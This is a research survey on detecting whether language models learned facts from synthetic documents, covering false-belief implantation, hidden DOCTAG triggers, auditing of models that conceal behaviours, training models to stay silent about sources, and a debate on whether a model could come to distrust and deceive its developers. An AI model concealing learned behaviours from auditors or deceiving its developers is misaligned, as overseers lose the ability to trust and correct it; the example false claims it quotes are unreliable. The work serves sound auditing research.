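These methods show that a model was trained on a narrow topic and what that topic was. They don't show that the training text was synthetic, since training on equally narrow natural text about baking would also tend to make baking words more likely everywhere.

Brzozowski and colleagues provide some evidence that narrow training on natural text can also leave readable traces. They finetuned Llama 3.2 1B on COPA, a set of commonsense questions about cause and effect from 2011, before language models could have written it. Contrastive decoding recovered the task and its format well enough to score 5 in all three gradings, while the Activation Difference Lens scored only 1 or 2. COPA also differs from the SDF documents in format and subject, and the researchers used different grading criteria for it, so the low Activation Difference Lens scores don't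 establish that natural text leaves a weaker trace in activations.

Another reason the average shift isn't a learned origin signal is that the finetuned model's activations contain roughly the same $\bar\delta$ for every statement, whether it is about cakes or Paris. The shift changes a linear probe's score by about the same amount for both statements, so it can't help the probe tell which one the model learned from synthetic text. A label attached to individual facts would be in the part of the difference that varies between statements, which averaging removes.

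Some of the recovered material reflects how the documents were made. Brzozowski and colleagues repeatedly found Dr. Elena Rodriguez, an expert invented by the document generator, who appeared as a baking researcher, a drug-committee chair or an archaeological chemist, depending on the model. For four of the five implanted facts, her name appeared in 25% to 56% of the training documents and in 14% to 48% of the texts recovered from the corresponding models. In 6 of the 20 summaries, the summarising model identified the training data as synthetic without being asked to, partly because one person held so many incompatible jobs.

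This is the closest any of these experiments comes to detecting synthetic origin, but nobody checked how often the same summarising model would call a natural corpus synthetic, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. It is also unclear why Rodriguez appeared in 49% of the texts recovered from the cake models but in only 0.5% of the cake documents the researchers searched. They suggest that a later rewriting step may have added her to documents outside that search.

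Another possibility is that the original models already associated her name with this style of document. Contrastive decoding amplifies tokens that training made more likely, but it doesn't suppress a name that is likely under both models. Sampling from the original models after the opening lines of a synthetic document would test this.

Kocher and colleagues found a trace of the synthetic documents' style in a model trained on false facts about both cakes and code comments. When they grouped tokens whose scores rose together, one group was about baking and another about code. A third was almost entirely word fragments in capital letters, which match the documents' headings. People also write headings in capitals, so the third group reflects a feature of the corpus but doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote it.

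### The control that would separate them

To tell whether a change in activations comes from the corpus being narrow or from it being synthetic, an experimenter can finetune a second copy of the same model on an equally narrow natural corpus of the kind described earlier. The two runs would need to match in number of documents, document length, format and the amount of web text mixed in. The experiment is practical for a broad topic such as baking, because people have written plenty of recipes and articles about it.

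For each topic $t$, the experimenter would then compute

$$o_t = \bar\delta_t^{\,\text{syn}} - \bar\delta_t^{\,\text{nat}}$$

If the two corpora match well, the effect of the topic largely cancels out. A single $o_t$ is still weak evidence of synthetic origin, because any two corpora differ in some way. A signal of synthetic origin should point in a similar direction for topics as different as cakes, concrete and election law. To test this, the experimenter can average $o_t$ over all topics but one and check whether the average distinguishes the two models for the remaining topic.

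Several additions would make a positive result easier to interpret:

- Two models trained on different halves of the same natural corpus would show how large a difference arises without any change in origin.
- Documents from a second generator would show whether the direction reflects synthetic text in general or one generator's habits.
- A language model could rewrite the natural documents without changing their facts, which would match the content of the two corpora much more closely.

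No published study appears to have run this control. None of the 33 models in the original study had a counterpart trained on natural documents about the same subject, and Brzozowski and colleagues leave a systematic study of naturally occurring text to future work.

Even a clear result would describe the model as a whole. To look for a trace attached to individual facts, the experimenter could run both versions of each model on bare statements and subtract the average shift:

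$$r(f) = h^{\text{ft}}(f) - h^{\text{orig}}(f) - \bar\delta$$

Here $f$ is a true statement that the model learned during finetuning, and $\bar\delta$ is the average shift at the same token position. If $r(f)$ distinguished facts taught by synthetic documents from equally well-learned facts taught by natural documents in the same training run, it would be much closer to a learned origin signal.

### When synthetic text is spread through pretraining

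The average shift in activations is much less useful if the synthetic documents cover thousands of subjects and are mixed with web pages from the start of training. No single topic then makes it useful for the model to shift its activations the same way on every input, and the mixing experiments suggest that little of the average shift would remain.

Tests on broader finetuning support the same conclusion. Minder and colleagues compared three models before and after general chat training and found no clear trace. The one partial exception was a few Chinese phrases, such as "on the basis of", at one position in a Qwen model. They also examined three models finetuned to interpret biomedical, food or satellite-type images. These datasets were more varied than the SDF corpora, and the traces were fainter, though the investigator could still sometimes identify the subject.

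The model whose activations are subtracted doesn't have to be the immediate predecessor. For ten SDF models, Minder and colleagues replaced the original chat model with the version from before chat training, and the investigator's grades did not change significantly. But that older version had never trained on the implanted documents, which were narrow and came last in training. If a model saw synthetic text throughout its pretraining, an auditor may have no version that hadn't trained on any.

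After very narrow training, an auditor sometimes doesn't need an earlier model for comparison. In one fully finetuned Gemma model, the trace of training was so strong that a Patchscope on the model's activations alone produced words about the training topic. The contrastive method with $\beta = 0$ also uses only the finetuned model. Both methods succeeded on models trained heavily on a single topic, which gives little reason to expect them to work when the synthetic text is spread across many topics.

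If an unrelated model is substituted for the missing one, subtracting activations is largely meaningless, because nothing makes two separately trained models use the same directions for the same concepts. Output scores are easier to compare, since Kocher and colleagues' method requires only that the models share a tokenizer, the system that divides text into tokens. But the result would reflect every difference in the two models' training, and synthetic text might be a small part of it.

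Developers are in a better position because they can save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different points in training. If they add most of the synthetic text in one stage, they can compare the checkpoints from before and after it, and also compare them with a control model trained on natural text during that stage. If synthetic text is present from the first step, they could train two small models from the same starting weights, with the documents in the same order, but replace the synthetic documents with natural ones for one of the models. This would show how synthetic text affects a small model, although a larger one might respond differently.

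## Asking the model and testing its behaviour

An auditor without an earlier checkpoint or access to activations can still ask the model about its training, have it rate documents, or argue with it about a claim. Slocum and colleagues tried all of these on models that had gone through SDF. They were measuring how firmly the models held the implanted claims, so several of the tests need an extra comparison before they provide evidence about where a claim came from.

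### Asking what the training was about

The most direct test is to tell the model that it was recently finetuned on false information and ask what that information might be. An answer counts as a hit if it contains specific information about the implanted fact. In one transcript, a model had learned false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. It answered that it was hard to pinpoint exact false facts, then listed areas where errors are common. Its first example was medical research, where it mentioned Relyvrio and the advisory committee's recommendation.

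Slocum and colleagues conclude that these answers reflect salience, which is how readily a model brings up trained material in contexts that don't call for it, rather than an ability to tell which of its beliefs someone planted. They asked the same question about true information, and the models named the implanted fact at similar rates. If the models had been picking out a claim that they represented as false, they should have named it less often when the question was about something true.

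The control rules out a sense of falsity, but the model could still have some access to when it learned a fact. Both versions of the question mention recent finetuning, so a model with that access would give the same answer to both. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' finetuned model could report the training stage of an alias, so a model can at least learn to use such information. An auditor could test for this by asking the model for something it learned long ago from ordinary web pages. If it names Relyvrio just as often, its answers contain no information about when or how it learned the fact.

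Salience is still the better explanation, because the implanted fact also comes up when nobody mentions finetuning. Slocum and colleagues asked questions at three distances from the Relyvrio claim:

- a closely related question, about how US regulators evaluate drugs for rare neurological diseases
- a distantly related one, about choosing a career in healthcare policy
- an unrelated one with tempting words in it, about making committee votes moving in a novel

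They counted any mention of the drug or the committee vote, whether or not the model repeated the false version. Models trained only on the synthetic documents mentioned the topic much more often than the original model. Cloud and Slocum (2025) suggest a likely reason in *Narrow finetuning is different*. When the training data are narrow, most of the model's behaviour has no effect on the loss, so training doesn't correct a habit of mentioning Relyvrio in career advice. The same bias leaves the readable traces that Minder and colleagues found in activations.

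Self-report also depends on the training recipe. Models trained only on the synthetic documents could name the implanted claim for some facts. Mixing in an equal amount of web text made this rarer, and adding the masked DOCTAG prefix almost eliminated it.

A yes-or-no question, such as "Did you learn this from synthetic documents?", would be harder to interpret. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), which tests whether models notice changes to their own output, cites evidence that models tend to say yes when asked whether they detected something. A better direct question about origin offers two options, "web pages" and "generated documents", and is asked about equal numbers of true facts from each source. A model that always prefers one option then scores 50%. Asking openly where a claim came from is unlikely to work, because the model may repeat a source invented in the documents. One model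 trained on false claims about financial markets credited them to a Dr. Elena Marconi, whose research exists only in the synthetic documents.

### Interviews and surprising beliefs

Models had difficulty identifying the implanted fact from a single question, so Slocum and colleagues also had a second language model interview them for four turns. The interviewer was told only that the model had recently learned something true or false, and it was asked to help the model work out what that was. These conversations could lead models to identify the fact accurately. An interviewer can follow up on any topic the model brings up, so a model with a weak tendency to mention Relyvrio has several chances to do so. The original model should be given the same interview, because a conversation about recent medical controversies could reach Relyvrio without any special training.

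Varied questioning also worked well on a larger set of models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models with hidden behaviours that they don't disclose when asked directly. The most effective auditing tools used other models to generate diverse prompts. Models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations. This is consistent with SDF making its subject salient, but the comparison is between two formats of training data, so it doesn't show how synthetic text differs from natural text.

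The most revealing question in Slocum and colleagues' tests was whether the model had any surprising or unconventional beliefs. The question doesn't mention training, yet models often answered it with the implanted fact. The documents' wording probably explains this. Slocum and colleagues found that words expressing surprise were much more common in the synthetic documents than in C4 web text. A generator explaining why bakers use 450 °F will tend to present it as an unexpected discovery, and the trained model learns that description along with the claim.

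Of all these questions, this one comes closest to detecting synthetic origin, because the document generator tends to describe facts as surprising. But people also write about facts they find surprising, so a model trained on thousands of human articles about the octopus's three hearts might give that fact as its answer. Such wording is also easy to avoid, and Slocum and colleagues advise anyone building model organisms to make sure the generator avoids it.

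### Asking models to rate the documents

To test whether a model recognises synthetic text, researchers can also ask it to read a document and rate how machine-generated it looks. Slocum and colleagues collected such ratings for 40 training documents on each topic. The original Llama 3.3 70B often rated these documents as nearly as synthetic as versions that opened with a warning that they were synthetic.

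Each finetuned model rated the synthetic documents on its own topic as more realistic than the original model had. When the documents made plausible claims, such as the invented result of a 2022 vote on abortion in Kansas, the finetuned models also rated them as more realistic than a sample of real web pages.

An auditor needs ratings from both the original and the finetuned model. Someone who asked only the finetuned model about the Kansas documents would conclude that they pass for natural text, without seeing that training had changed the rating. The original model's ratings measure how recognisable the documents were as synthetic when training began. Comparing the two models' ratings shows how training changed them, but not why.

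A realism rating depends on both style and content, so the change could have several causes. The model may have adapted to the generator's style or memorised the particular documents. It may also rate an article about the Kansas vote as more realistic because it now treats the result as true. Ratings of other kinds of document would help separate these explanations.

| Documents that both models rate | What a higher realism rating after training would suggest |
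|---|---|
| Unseen synthetic documents on the same topic | The effect doesn't depend on memorising particular documents |
| Synthetic documents on other topics, from the same generator | The model has grown used to the generator's style |
| Articles by people that assert the implanted claim | The claim itself now seems more plausible |
| Ordinary web pages | The model uses the rating scale differently |

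The choice of rater matters even without finetuning. When Slocum and colleagues revised the documents over further rounds, the original Llama's ratings hardly changed, and the finetuned models rated the documents slightly more realistic. Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model from Anthropic, rated them more synthetic, although one purpose of the revision was to remove obvious signs of generation. A developer who revises documents until one model rates them as realistic can't assume that another model will do the same.

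### Putting the claim under pressure

If a model had information that a claim came from an unreliable source, pressure might lead it to drop the claim. Slocum and colleagues tested this with open-ended questions about the implanted fact. A judge model read descriptions of both the false world and the real one, then decided which of them each answer matched. It could also call an answer ambiguous, and the researchers discarded those answers. With $F$ answers that match the false world and $T$ that match the real one, the score is

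$$\text{implanted belief rate} = \frac{F}{F+T}$$

This rule can hide a loss of confidence. A model that gives 40 false answers, 10 true ones and 50 ambiguous ones scores 80%, the same as a model that gives 80 false answers and 20 true ones. An auditor should also report the share of ambiguous answers, because pressure may make a model's answers ambiguous before it reverses them.

The main pressure tests worked as follows.

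| Test | What the model faces | Result after SDF |
|---|---|---|
| First principles | A system prompt says that the model has just learned something false and should answer with what it actually believes | The score falls only slightly |
| Critique | The model reads an answer that asserts the claim, and must say what is false in it before answering again | It usually misses the falsehood, except for the least plausible claims |
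| Debate | Claude 4 Sonnet argues against the claim over four turns | The model usually keeps the claim, and often argues back |
| Longer reasoning | The model must think critically for longer before answering | No consistent change |

Models given the claim only in a system prompt did much worse. When told to answer from first principles, one of these models correctly answered that Kansas voters had rejected the abortion amendment. The model trained on synthetic documents answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, "according to verified information".

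In the critique test, models sometimes caught more falsehoods when told that another model had written the answer than when told it was their own. The trained Kansas model still missed the main error. It raised a confused objection about whether a six-week abortion ban remained blocked, then repeated that the amendment had passed.

Some models gave answers that agreed with a claim in one test and contradicted it in another. The model trained on the inverse cube law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to critique a text. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that beliefs implanted through SDF may depend on context or amount to role-play. It also suggests that context-dependence comes mostly from a belief's content rather than its origin. If so, an auditor shouldn't treat inconsistent answers about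 gravity as a sign of synthetic training.

The debate test may be easier to pass than it sounds. In the published transcript about Kansas, the debater mainly argues that a 52% to 48% vote is too narrow to have such immediate legal effects. This argument is weak because narrow votes often change the law, and the debater never cites the real result.

Stronger evidence had a larger effect. Slocum and colleagues gave models a simulated web search whose results described the real world, and this greatly reduced their belief in the implanted claims. When the results instead supported the false claim, the original model largely abandoned the true fact, which it had learned from natural text. The two shifts were about equally large for most kinds of claim. The models were responding to authoritative text in the prompt, whether or not it was true.

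This is the closest the pressure tests come to comparing synthetic with natural training, and it shows no sign that the model abandoned the implanted facts more easily. A proper test of whether origin matters would apply the same pressure to facts learned from synthetic and natural text that the model holds with equal confidence. Otherwise, the model could give up a claim about gravity sooner just because it conflicts with the rest of what it knows about physics.

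Slocum and colleagues used six implanted facts to test the effect of longer reasoning on Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers. They prompted it to think for up to 30 steps, to analyse in increasing depth, or to imagine that it had anything from five seconds to a full working day. They also forced it to use an exact number of tokens. Once the model had taken a position on a claim, it reversed that position in at most 10% of its reasoning traces. One trace about cakes mentioned the common advice of 350 °F but still concluded that 450 °F was right.

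The experiment stopped at 1,200 tokens because the model only repeated itself beyond that point, so it can't show how a model that uses much longer reasoning well would behave. Slocum and colleagues also suggest that current training gives models little incentive to question their own factual beliefs. If so, a model could have evidence against a claim and never use it.

The researchers also tested whether the trained models were only pretending that the false claims were true. They told the original model to pretend that a false claim was true, then put it in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. In those situations, it asserted subtle claims and claims about past events much less often than the trained models did. Pretending therefore doesn't explain the trained models' behaviour very well.

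### Beliefs that depend on the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger ran a similar pushback test on their models that accept claims from a tag in the prompt. They had trained Qwen3-8B on documents that each covered one of 1,025 facts, with a tag stating the fact before each document. They then tested it with new false facts.

The pushback test has three turns. In the first, the user asks what the model knows about the claim and whether the claim is accurate. In the second, the user says that reliable sources contradict the claim. In the third, the user says they have checked authoritative references and tells the model to correct itself. The model passes only if it asserts the claim in all three turns.

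The test covered 80 facts, with four conversations about each. The original model, with the fact in its prompt, passed 0.6% of the time, and the trained model passed 47% of the time. Further reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for using the fact without citing the prompt as its source, raised this to 55%. In a comparison on 25 facts, models each trained on a single fact with ordinary SDF did better than either of these trained versions.

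The difference may be due less to the prompt than to the amount of supporting material. Each ordinary SDF model was trained on roughly 10,000 documents about its fact, so it had learned many details it could use to defend that fact. The prompted model was given one sentence and had to generate the other details itself.

The prompted models' outputs also sometimes attributed a claim to its source, with remarks such as "the provided facts state". These remarks were more common for events after the knowledge cutoff, when the prompt was the only source of information. They report where a claim came from, but the source is visible in the prompt, so they don't show that a model could do the same for a fact stored in its weights.

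Pushback results only partly matched internal measurements. In the version trained with reinforcement learning, the model maintained claims under pushback less often when the Jacobian lens showed more falsity words for them, with a rank correlation of −0.37. In the version without reinforcement learning, the correlation was 0.03. An auditor therefore can't substitute one test for the other.

Sutradhar and Roger also ran a test that needs output probabilities but no activations. They asked models whether a named thing is real or fictional, began the answer with "It is", and computed

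$$p(e) = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real}) + P(\text{fictional})}$$

for each entity $e$. The invented entities included a mineral called orrenite and a river called the Ondari. The original model gave these invented things an average probability of being real of only 0.01. In models that had gone through ordinary SDF on one false fact, the average was 0.34. Their average for real entities hardly changed, from 0.95 to 0.96.

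This behavioural change extends well beyond the implanted fact, so an auditor can test for it without knowing what the training was about. The test requires a baseline from the original model or a close relative, and its result applies to the model as a whole, not to individual facts. It is also unclear whether synthetic text causes the change. Training on equally confident false articles written by people might have the same effect, and training on true synthetic documents might not.

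### How the tag hides what a model learned

The DOCTAG prefix reduces unprompted mentions of the implanted topic because the model can use the prefix to predict when that topic is coming. Suppose half of the training texts are about baking and half are web pages, with no tag on either. At the start of a text, nothing indicates which kind it is, so the model's best prediction gives baking about half the probability. This encourages the model to predict baking everywhere.

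When every synthetic document begins with DOCTAG, the tag almost perfectly predicts whether a text is about baking. The model can therefore learn the claim but predict the topic only in texts that begin with the tag. Without the web pages, every training text has the tag, so the model has no untagged examples to learn from. Slocum and colleagues found that removing the web pages made the implanted fact more salient again.

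When Slocum and colleagues trained on the tag instead of masking it, the models adopted the claims less fully on some tests. They also tried a penalty that keeps the model's predictions on web text close to the original model's. The penalty reduced salience only when it was very strong, and worked less well than the tag.

The tag limits when the model brings up the topic unprompted, but the model still uses the claim where it is relevant. A model trained with the tag on a false theory about financial traders built that theory into its design when asked to improve a trading algorithm. Models trained on English documents also gave answers that matched the implanted claims when questioned in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

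A test without the trigger can therefore miss much of what the model learned in finetuning. An untagged question about recent finetuning resembles the web pages and chats in which the model learned not to bring up cakes. The model may not name any topic from its finetuning in reply, yet write whole articles about frozen butter when its prompt begins with DOCTAG.

Sutradhar and Roger found that the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, affected whether a belief stayed confined to a tag. With the false fact in the tag, all three rates they tried produced the same level of belief within 64 steps. Without the tag, belief rose at the two higher rates but stayed at the untrained model's level at the lowest. An auditor who left out the tag would have found no change in the model trained at the lowest rate, even though its training had worked.

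A developer who knows the trigger should run every behavioural test with and without it. An outside auditor usually doesn't know the trigger. It could be an artificial tag, but the model may also learn to treat a layout or a kind of opening line as the trigger if all the synthetic documents share it. The auditor has some chance of finding the trigger by letting the model continue plain text from many different openings.

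### What silence can show

If a model answers the finetuning question 100 times and never mentions the implanted fact, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would mention the fact in less than about 3% of its answers to that question. This is useful to someone who builds model organisms and wants to be sure that a simple question won't expose the models. The result is more convincing if a second model, trained on the same documents without the tag, does mention the fact, because this shows that the question can reveal it.

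The result doesn't extend to other questions. A model whose answers don't mention its finetuning may still reveal the fact when someone asks it about surprising beliefs.

Developers can also train a model to stay silent, as with the models in Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark. In Sutradhar and Roger's experiments, reinforcement learning similarly made models less likely to report where a fact came from. In one early run, the share of answers that used the tagged fact without citing the prompt rose from 6% to 90%. Sutradhar and Roger warn that such training could teach a model to stop mentioning the tag without changing how much it believes the fact.

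Silence is weakest as evidence that a learned origin signal is absent, because a model may hold information that it can't put into words. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a way around this for learned behaviours. The method has three steps:

1. Train many copies of a model, each to show a different known behaviour.
2. Train one small add-on to the weights that makes any of these copies describe its own behaviour when asked.
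3. Apply the add-on to copies left out of the second step, and have a judge score the accuracy of their descriptions from 1 to 10.

An auditor could adapt the method in *Introspection Adapters* to test for origin by training many models on true facts, some from synthetic documents and others from natural ones. The auditor would then train the add-on to make each model report which kind of document a fact came from. If the add-on worked on new models and new facts, the models must have held information related to origin that they hadn't reported when asked, although recency and repetition would need the same controls as in a probe experiment. If it failed, that would be stronger evidence that the models lacked this information than their failure to answer a direct question, but only for training recipes like those used to train the add-on.

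## What a detectable signal says about belief

Suppose a probe can identify which of a model's facts came from synthetic text, even after controls for recency, repetition and style. A developer who wants the model to believe those facts still wouldn't know whether to worry, because the model may not use the information the probe decodes. Even if it does, it may believe the facts as strongly as it would have if the same documents had looked natural.

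A model may believe a claim even when a probe can detect that the claim was implanted. Slocum and colleagues' adversarial probe picked out implanted technical falsehoods in a small model, while a larger model defended claims of the same kind in debate. A model could also use a signal of a text's origin without discounting the text's claims, for instance by answering questions about the 450 °F cake in the style of a generated food magazine.

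To measure discounting, an experimenter can train two copies of a model on the same claim, using documents that differ only in some mark of unreliability. Let $b_0$ be the rate at which the model asserts the claim before training, $b_u$ the rate after training on unmarked documents, and $b_m$ the rate after training on marked ones. Then

$$\text{discount} = \frac{b_u - b_m}{b_u - b_0}$$

A discount of 0 means the mark made no difference, and a discount of 1 means the model learned nothing from the marked documents. Measuring the discount does not require finding a trace of the mark in the activations.

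A model might discount a claim while training on it, and so never come to believe it, or much later, when it reflects on what it has learned. Nearly all the experiments concern discounting during training, but the current dispute about synthetic data is mostly about later reflection.

### Teaching a model which source to trust

The best evidence that models can weigh sources during training comes from Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. (Dmitrii Krasheninnikov also led the later study of training order.) They finetuned Pythia-2.8B in two stages:

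1. They took 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each, and replaced every name with a random alias such as "xyz".
2. They wrote definitions that link an alias to a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The first word is a tag, one of two random strings that mean nothing to the model at the start.
3. In the first stage, they trained the model on definitions and on questions with answers. When a definition had the reliable tag, the answers fitted the person it named, so xyz was a queen. When it had the unreliable tag, they never did. A definition might say that abc is Socrates, while the answers describe someone who lived in the UK.
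4. In the second stage, they trained the model on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. This stage had no questions or answers, so the tag was the only hint about which definitions to trust.
5. They then asked the model questions about the new aliases.

The model's answers agreed with the new definitions more often when those definitions had the reliable tag. The gap was small, but it persisted over 20 runs with different tags and aliases. The model learned to predict both kinds of definition about equally well, with almost the same training loss, so an auditor who compared only losses would have missed that it applied the reliably tagged ones more when answering questions.

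The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training changed how the model learned from later text. The effect first appeared at about a billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. It disappeared when the tag did not predict reliability. When the tag was right 95% of the time, the model relied on it too much and absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag.

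*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) explains such results as inference to the best explanation, in which the model adopts the hypothesis that a source is reliable because that hypothesis accounts for the answers in the training data. One result doesn't fully fit this explanation. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one. They couldn't explain this, and the reliable tag did best when all the training took place in one stage.

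### A discount that a probe can't find

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' preferred explanation concerns the updates that training makes. Let $g_d$ be the gradient of the loss on a definition and $g_q$ the gradient of the loss on a question about the same alias. A small training step on the definition changes the weights by $-\eta g_d$, which changes the loss on the question by approximately

$$\Delta L_q \approx -\eta\, g_d\cdot g_q$$

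If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answer. After the first stage, the researchers measured this similarity for people the model had not yet trained on and found that it was higher for definitions with the reliable tag. The tag therefore seems to make a definition's update more useful for answering questions. This explanation is incomplete because it doesn't cover how the first stage produced the difference.

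They also tested whether the model retains which tag a definition had. A linear probe on the activations for a question about an alias could not identify the tag used in its definition. The probe succeeded when they changed the order of the definitions from "tag, alias, name" to "alias, tag, name". This is probably because a language model learns to predict later words from earlier ones, so it learns to predict the tag from the alias only if the tag comes after the alias.

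In the original word order, the model gave the two sources different weight even though a linear probe could not distinguish them. A failed search for an origin signal therefore doesn't rule out discounting. Word order may also matter for real documents. A label at the top of an article comes before the claim, so training does little to make the model recall the label when the claim appears again. Machine-written style continues after the claim, so it is somewhat more likely to leave a lasting trace.

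All of this comes from toy data, as the researchers acknowledge. In their experiment, the tag was informative because the training data contradicted one source and confirmed the other. A model would learn to discount machine-written text in the same way only if such text had been a poor guide to the rest of its training data. Training on web spam might have this effect, but training on accurate generated textbooks could have the opposite one. Sutradhar and Roger deliberately trained a model to trust whatever appeared inside a tag in its prompt, and its acceptance of new false claims was still rising as they added training facts.

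### Credibility, disclaimers and pretending

Making the documents more realistic had mattered little, so Slocum and colleagues tested signs of unreliability that a model might already understand from pretraining. They changed the documents' apparent sources, told models about synthetic document finetuning (SDF), and finally labelled the documents as false.

| Change | Effect on belief in the implanted claims |
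|---|---|
| Replace invented experts and institutions with famous ones, or with believable invented ones | None |
| Remove all affiliations and signs of credibility | None |
| Replace technical language with everyday language | Lower on some tests |
| Train on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about SDF before implanting the claim | None |
| Put that blog post in the system prompt after implanting the claim | None |
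| Open every document with a warning that it is synthetic and meant to instil a false belief | Lower only for egregious claims |
| Add a summary of exactly which parts are false | Lower only for egregious claims |
| Train on chats whose system prompt gives the false story and tells the model to pretend it is true | No belief once the prompt is removed |

The result for everyday language is hard to interpret because the rewriting also made the documents more generic. The effect was clearest on a test where the model chooses the more likely of two technical descriptions, one of the real world and one of the false world, so unfamiliar vocabulary may explain some of it.

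When asked whether documents with warnings were trustworthy, models easily recognised that the documents were false. Training on these documents still implanted their plausible claims about as well as training on documents without warnings. Even a prefix that called each one a fake document from "Makebelievistan" reduced belief only in egregious claims.

These results are compatible with the tag experiment, though they seem to contradict it. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' main experiment, the tag perfectly predicted whether a definition was right, whereas a professor's name in a web article is a much weaker cue. Also, if 40,000 documents are far more than a model needs to adopt a plausible claim, each document could teach it somewhat less without lowering its final belief. Repeating the test with about 2,000 documents, when belief is only beginning to form, would be more sensitive to this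 difference.

The instruction to pretend was the only change that fully prevented belief, and it did so only in chats. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model attributes what it learns to a role it is playing, so its ordinary answers don't change. Alternatively, a model told to pretend may already be able to produce the required replies, so training has little to correct. In either case, a future model that privately treated synthetic documents as an exercise might learn less from them than we would expect from its training loss.

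### Negation Neglect

*Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, May 2026) is devoted to the result about warnings. One of its invented claims is that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. About 10,000 generated documents support the claim, including Reddit threads about whether he should have spent £4 million on a training facility. The flagged version surrounds the text with strongly worded statements that the story is false.

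Training on documents flagged with warnings raised the average belief rate from 2.5% to 88.6%, compared with 92.4% for documents without warnings. The warnings therefore reduced the rise by only about 4% (3.8 of 89.9 percentage points). This failure is specific to training, because models interpret such warnings correctly when the warnings appear in a prompt.

Mayne and colleagues attribute this to a bias in finetuning towards representing the claims as true. Weights that encode both the story and the fact that it is false exist, but they are unstable, and further training moves the model away from them. The relative amount of text may contribute, since in a long article about Sheeran's victory, representing the victory as real helps the model predict hundreds of words, while representing it as false mainly helps it predict the warnings.

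The effect largely disappears when the negation is part of the claim itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100 metres". The model then learns to predict a true statement, with no separate label that it could fail to apply. An early experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggests that small models may still struggle with this. They trained a model on definitions that used "is" and "isn't" instead of random tags. When asked directly for a name, the model showed better learning of the "is" definitions than the "isn't" ones, but not when asked about attributes such as nationality.

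Negation Neglect also affects behaviour. Mayne and colleagues found that a model trained on examples of misconduct labelled as forbidden adopted the misconduct almost as often as one trained on the same examples without the labels.

If an explicit warning barely lowers a model's belief, the much subtler signs of machine writing are unlikely to lower it much by themselves. But the warning might have changed the model in some other way that a probe could detect and a belief rate can't show.

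### Making the label stick

Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, tried to attach the label by changing the training updates instead of the text. The method, published in July, works on LoRA finetuning, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on. A separate network called Goggles reads the activations and gradients at each part of the add-on and computes a correction $\hat r$. The add-on then trains on

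$$g' = g + \hat r$$

where $g$ is the ordinary gradient. Goggles has no role after training, when the add-on works like any other.

Penman trained Goggles on about 40,000 documents covering 4,000 invented subjects, plus four of Mayne and colleagues' six scenarios. For each subject, a teacher copy of the model answered questions with a prompt explaining that the material was fictional. Penman then trained new add-ons on the documents through Goggles and adjusted Goggles until the model's answers with these add-ons, given without any such prompt, resembled the teacher's. After that, Goggles stayed fixed and could process documents outside its training set.

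The tests used Qwen3-8B. The table gives the share of answers that treated the planted material as false.

| Training | Sheeran | Invented dentist | 24 invented novelists | 50 other invented subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without flags | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents with flags | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Documents without flags, through Goggles | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| The same, with Goggles trained to name a source | 99% | 90% | 93% | 98% |

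The version in the last row attributes the documents to a test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Models trained with this version gave that source in 79% of their answers rejecting a claim about the dentist, 10% of those rejecting a claim about Sheeran, and none of their answers to neutral questions.

This result shows that a model can learn and store a signal of a text's origin, and that the signal can affect belief. But the model learned it from a teacher that had access to the source, so the result doesn't show whether ordinary training would produce such a signal.

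Penman tested the method only on add-ons to one 8-billion-parameter model, and each new label requires about 190 hours of GPU time. The label may also not work if the learning rate is lower than the one used to train Goggles. Training the model directly to imitate the prompted teacher worked about as well on Sheeran and the dentist, but it needs new questions and teacher answers for every subject.

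### Could models come to distrust their developers?

In 2026, researchers began to argue about what would happen if a model recognised the synthetic documents that developers use to shape its values. The main example was *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), in which Tice, Radmard and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. About 1% of one model's training text was synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations.

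The researchers then gave the model scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. It chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the synthetic documents. On questions from textbooks, for which the researchers had generated no documents, the rates were 6% and 40%. Much of the difference remained after both models received the same chat training.

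*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a post on LessWrong, argues that this could go wrong in more capable models. It also names Kutasov and colleagues' work on Claude as an example of the practice. The argument has four steps:

1. Language models are good at inferring who wrote a text. Nothing else in the training data refers to the synthetic stories, so a capable model should be able to recognise them as fabricated.
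2. Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed that models can learn differently from documents of different quality, so models may also represent real and fabricated documents differently.
3. Chat training gives the model a personality, which has to make sense of the fact that its developers filled its training data with invented evidence.
4. One familiar story fits that fact well: a child whose parents lied about the world, who discovers the lie and rebels. A model that identified with this character might deceive its developers.

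The author calls the argument speculative and prefers honest training data, such as Claude's constitution, which tries to shape the model's principles without changing its picture of the world.

One commenter replied that there was no evidence for the predicted resentment. If models can resent training at all, a model with no particular values might be more likely to resent later attempts to give it values than a well-disposed model would be to resent its earlier training. The commenter also cited Slocum and colleagues' finding that source credibility hardly matters.

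Another commenter questioned when the model would discount the documents. To do so during training, it would have to understand its situation at that stage, which the commenter doesn't expect by default even in much more capable models. Otherwise, it would have to recall the documents in detail later. By then it would have trained on many other synthetic documents, for purposes such as learning about research papers, and would have no obvious reason to single out the ones about alignment.

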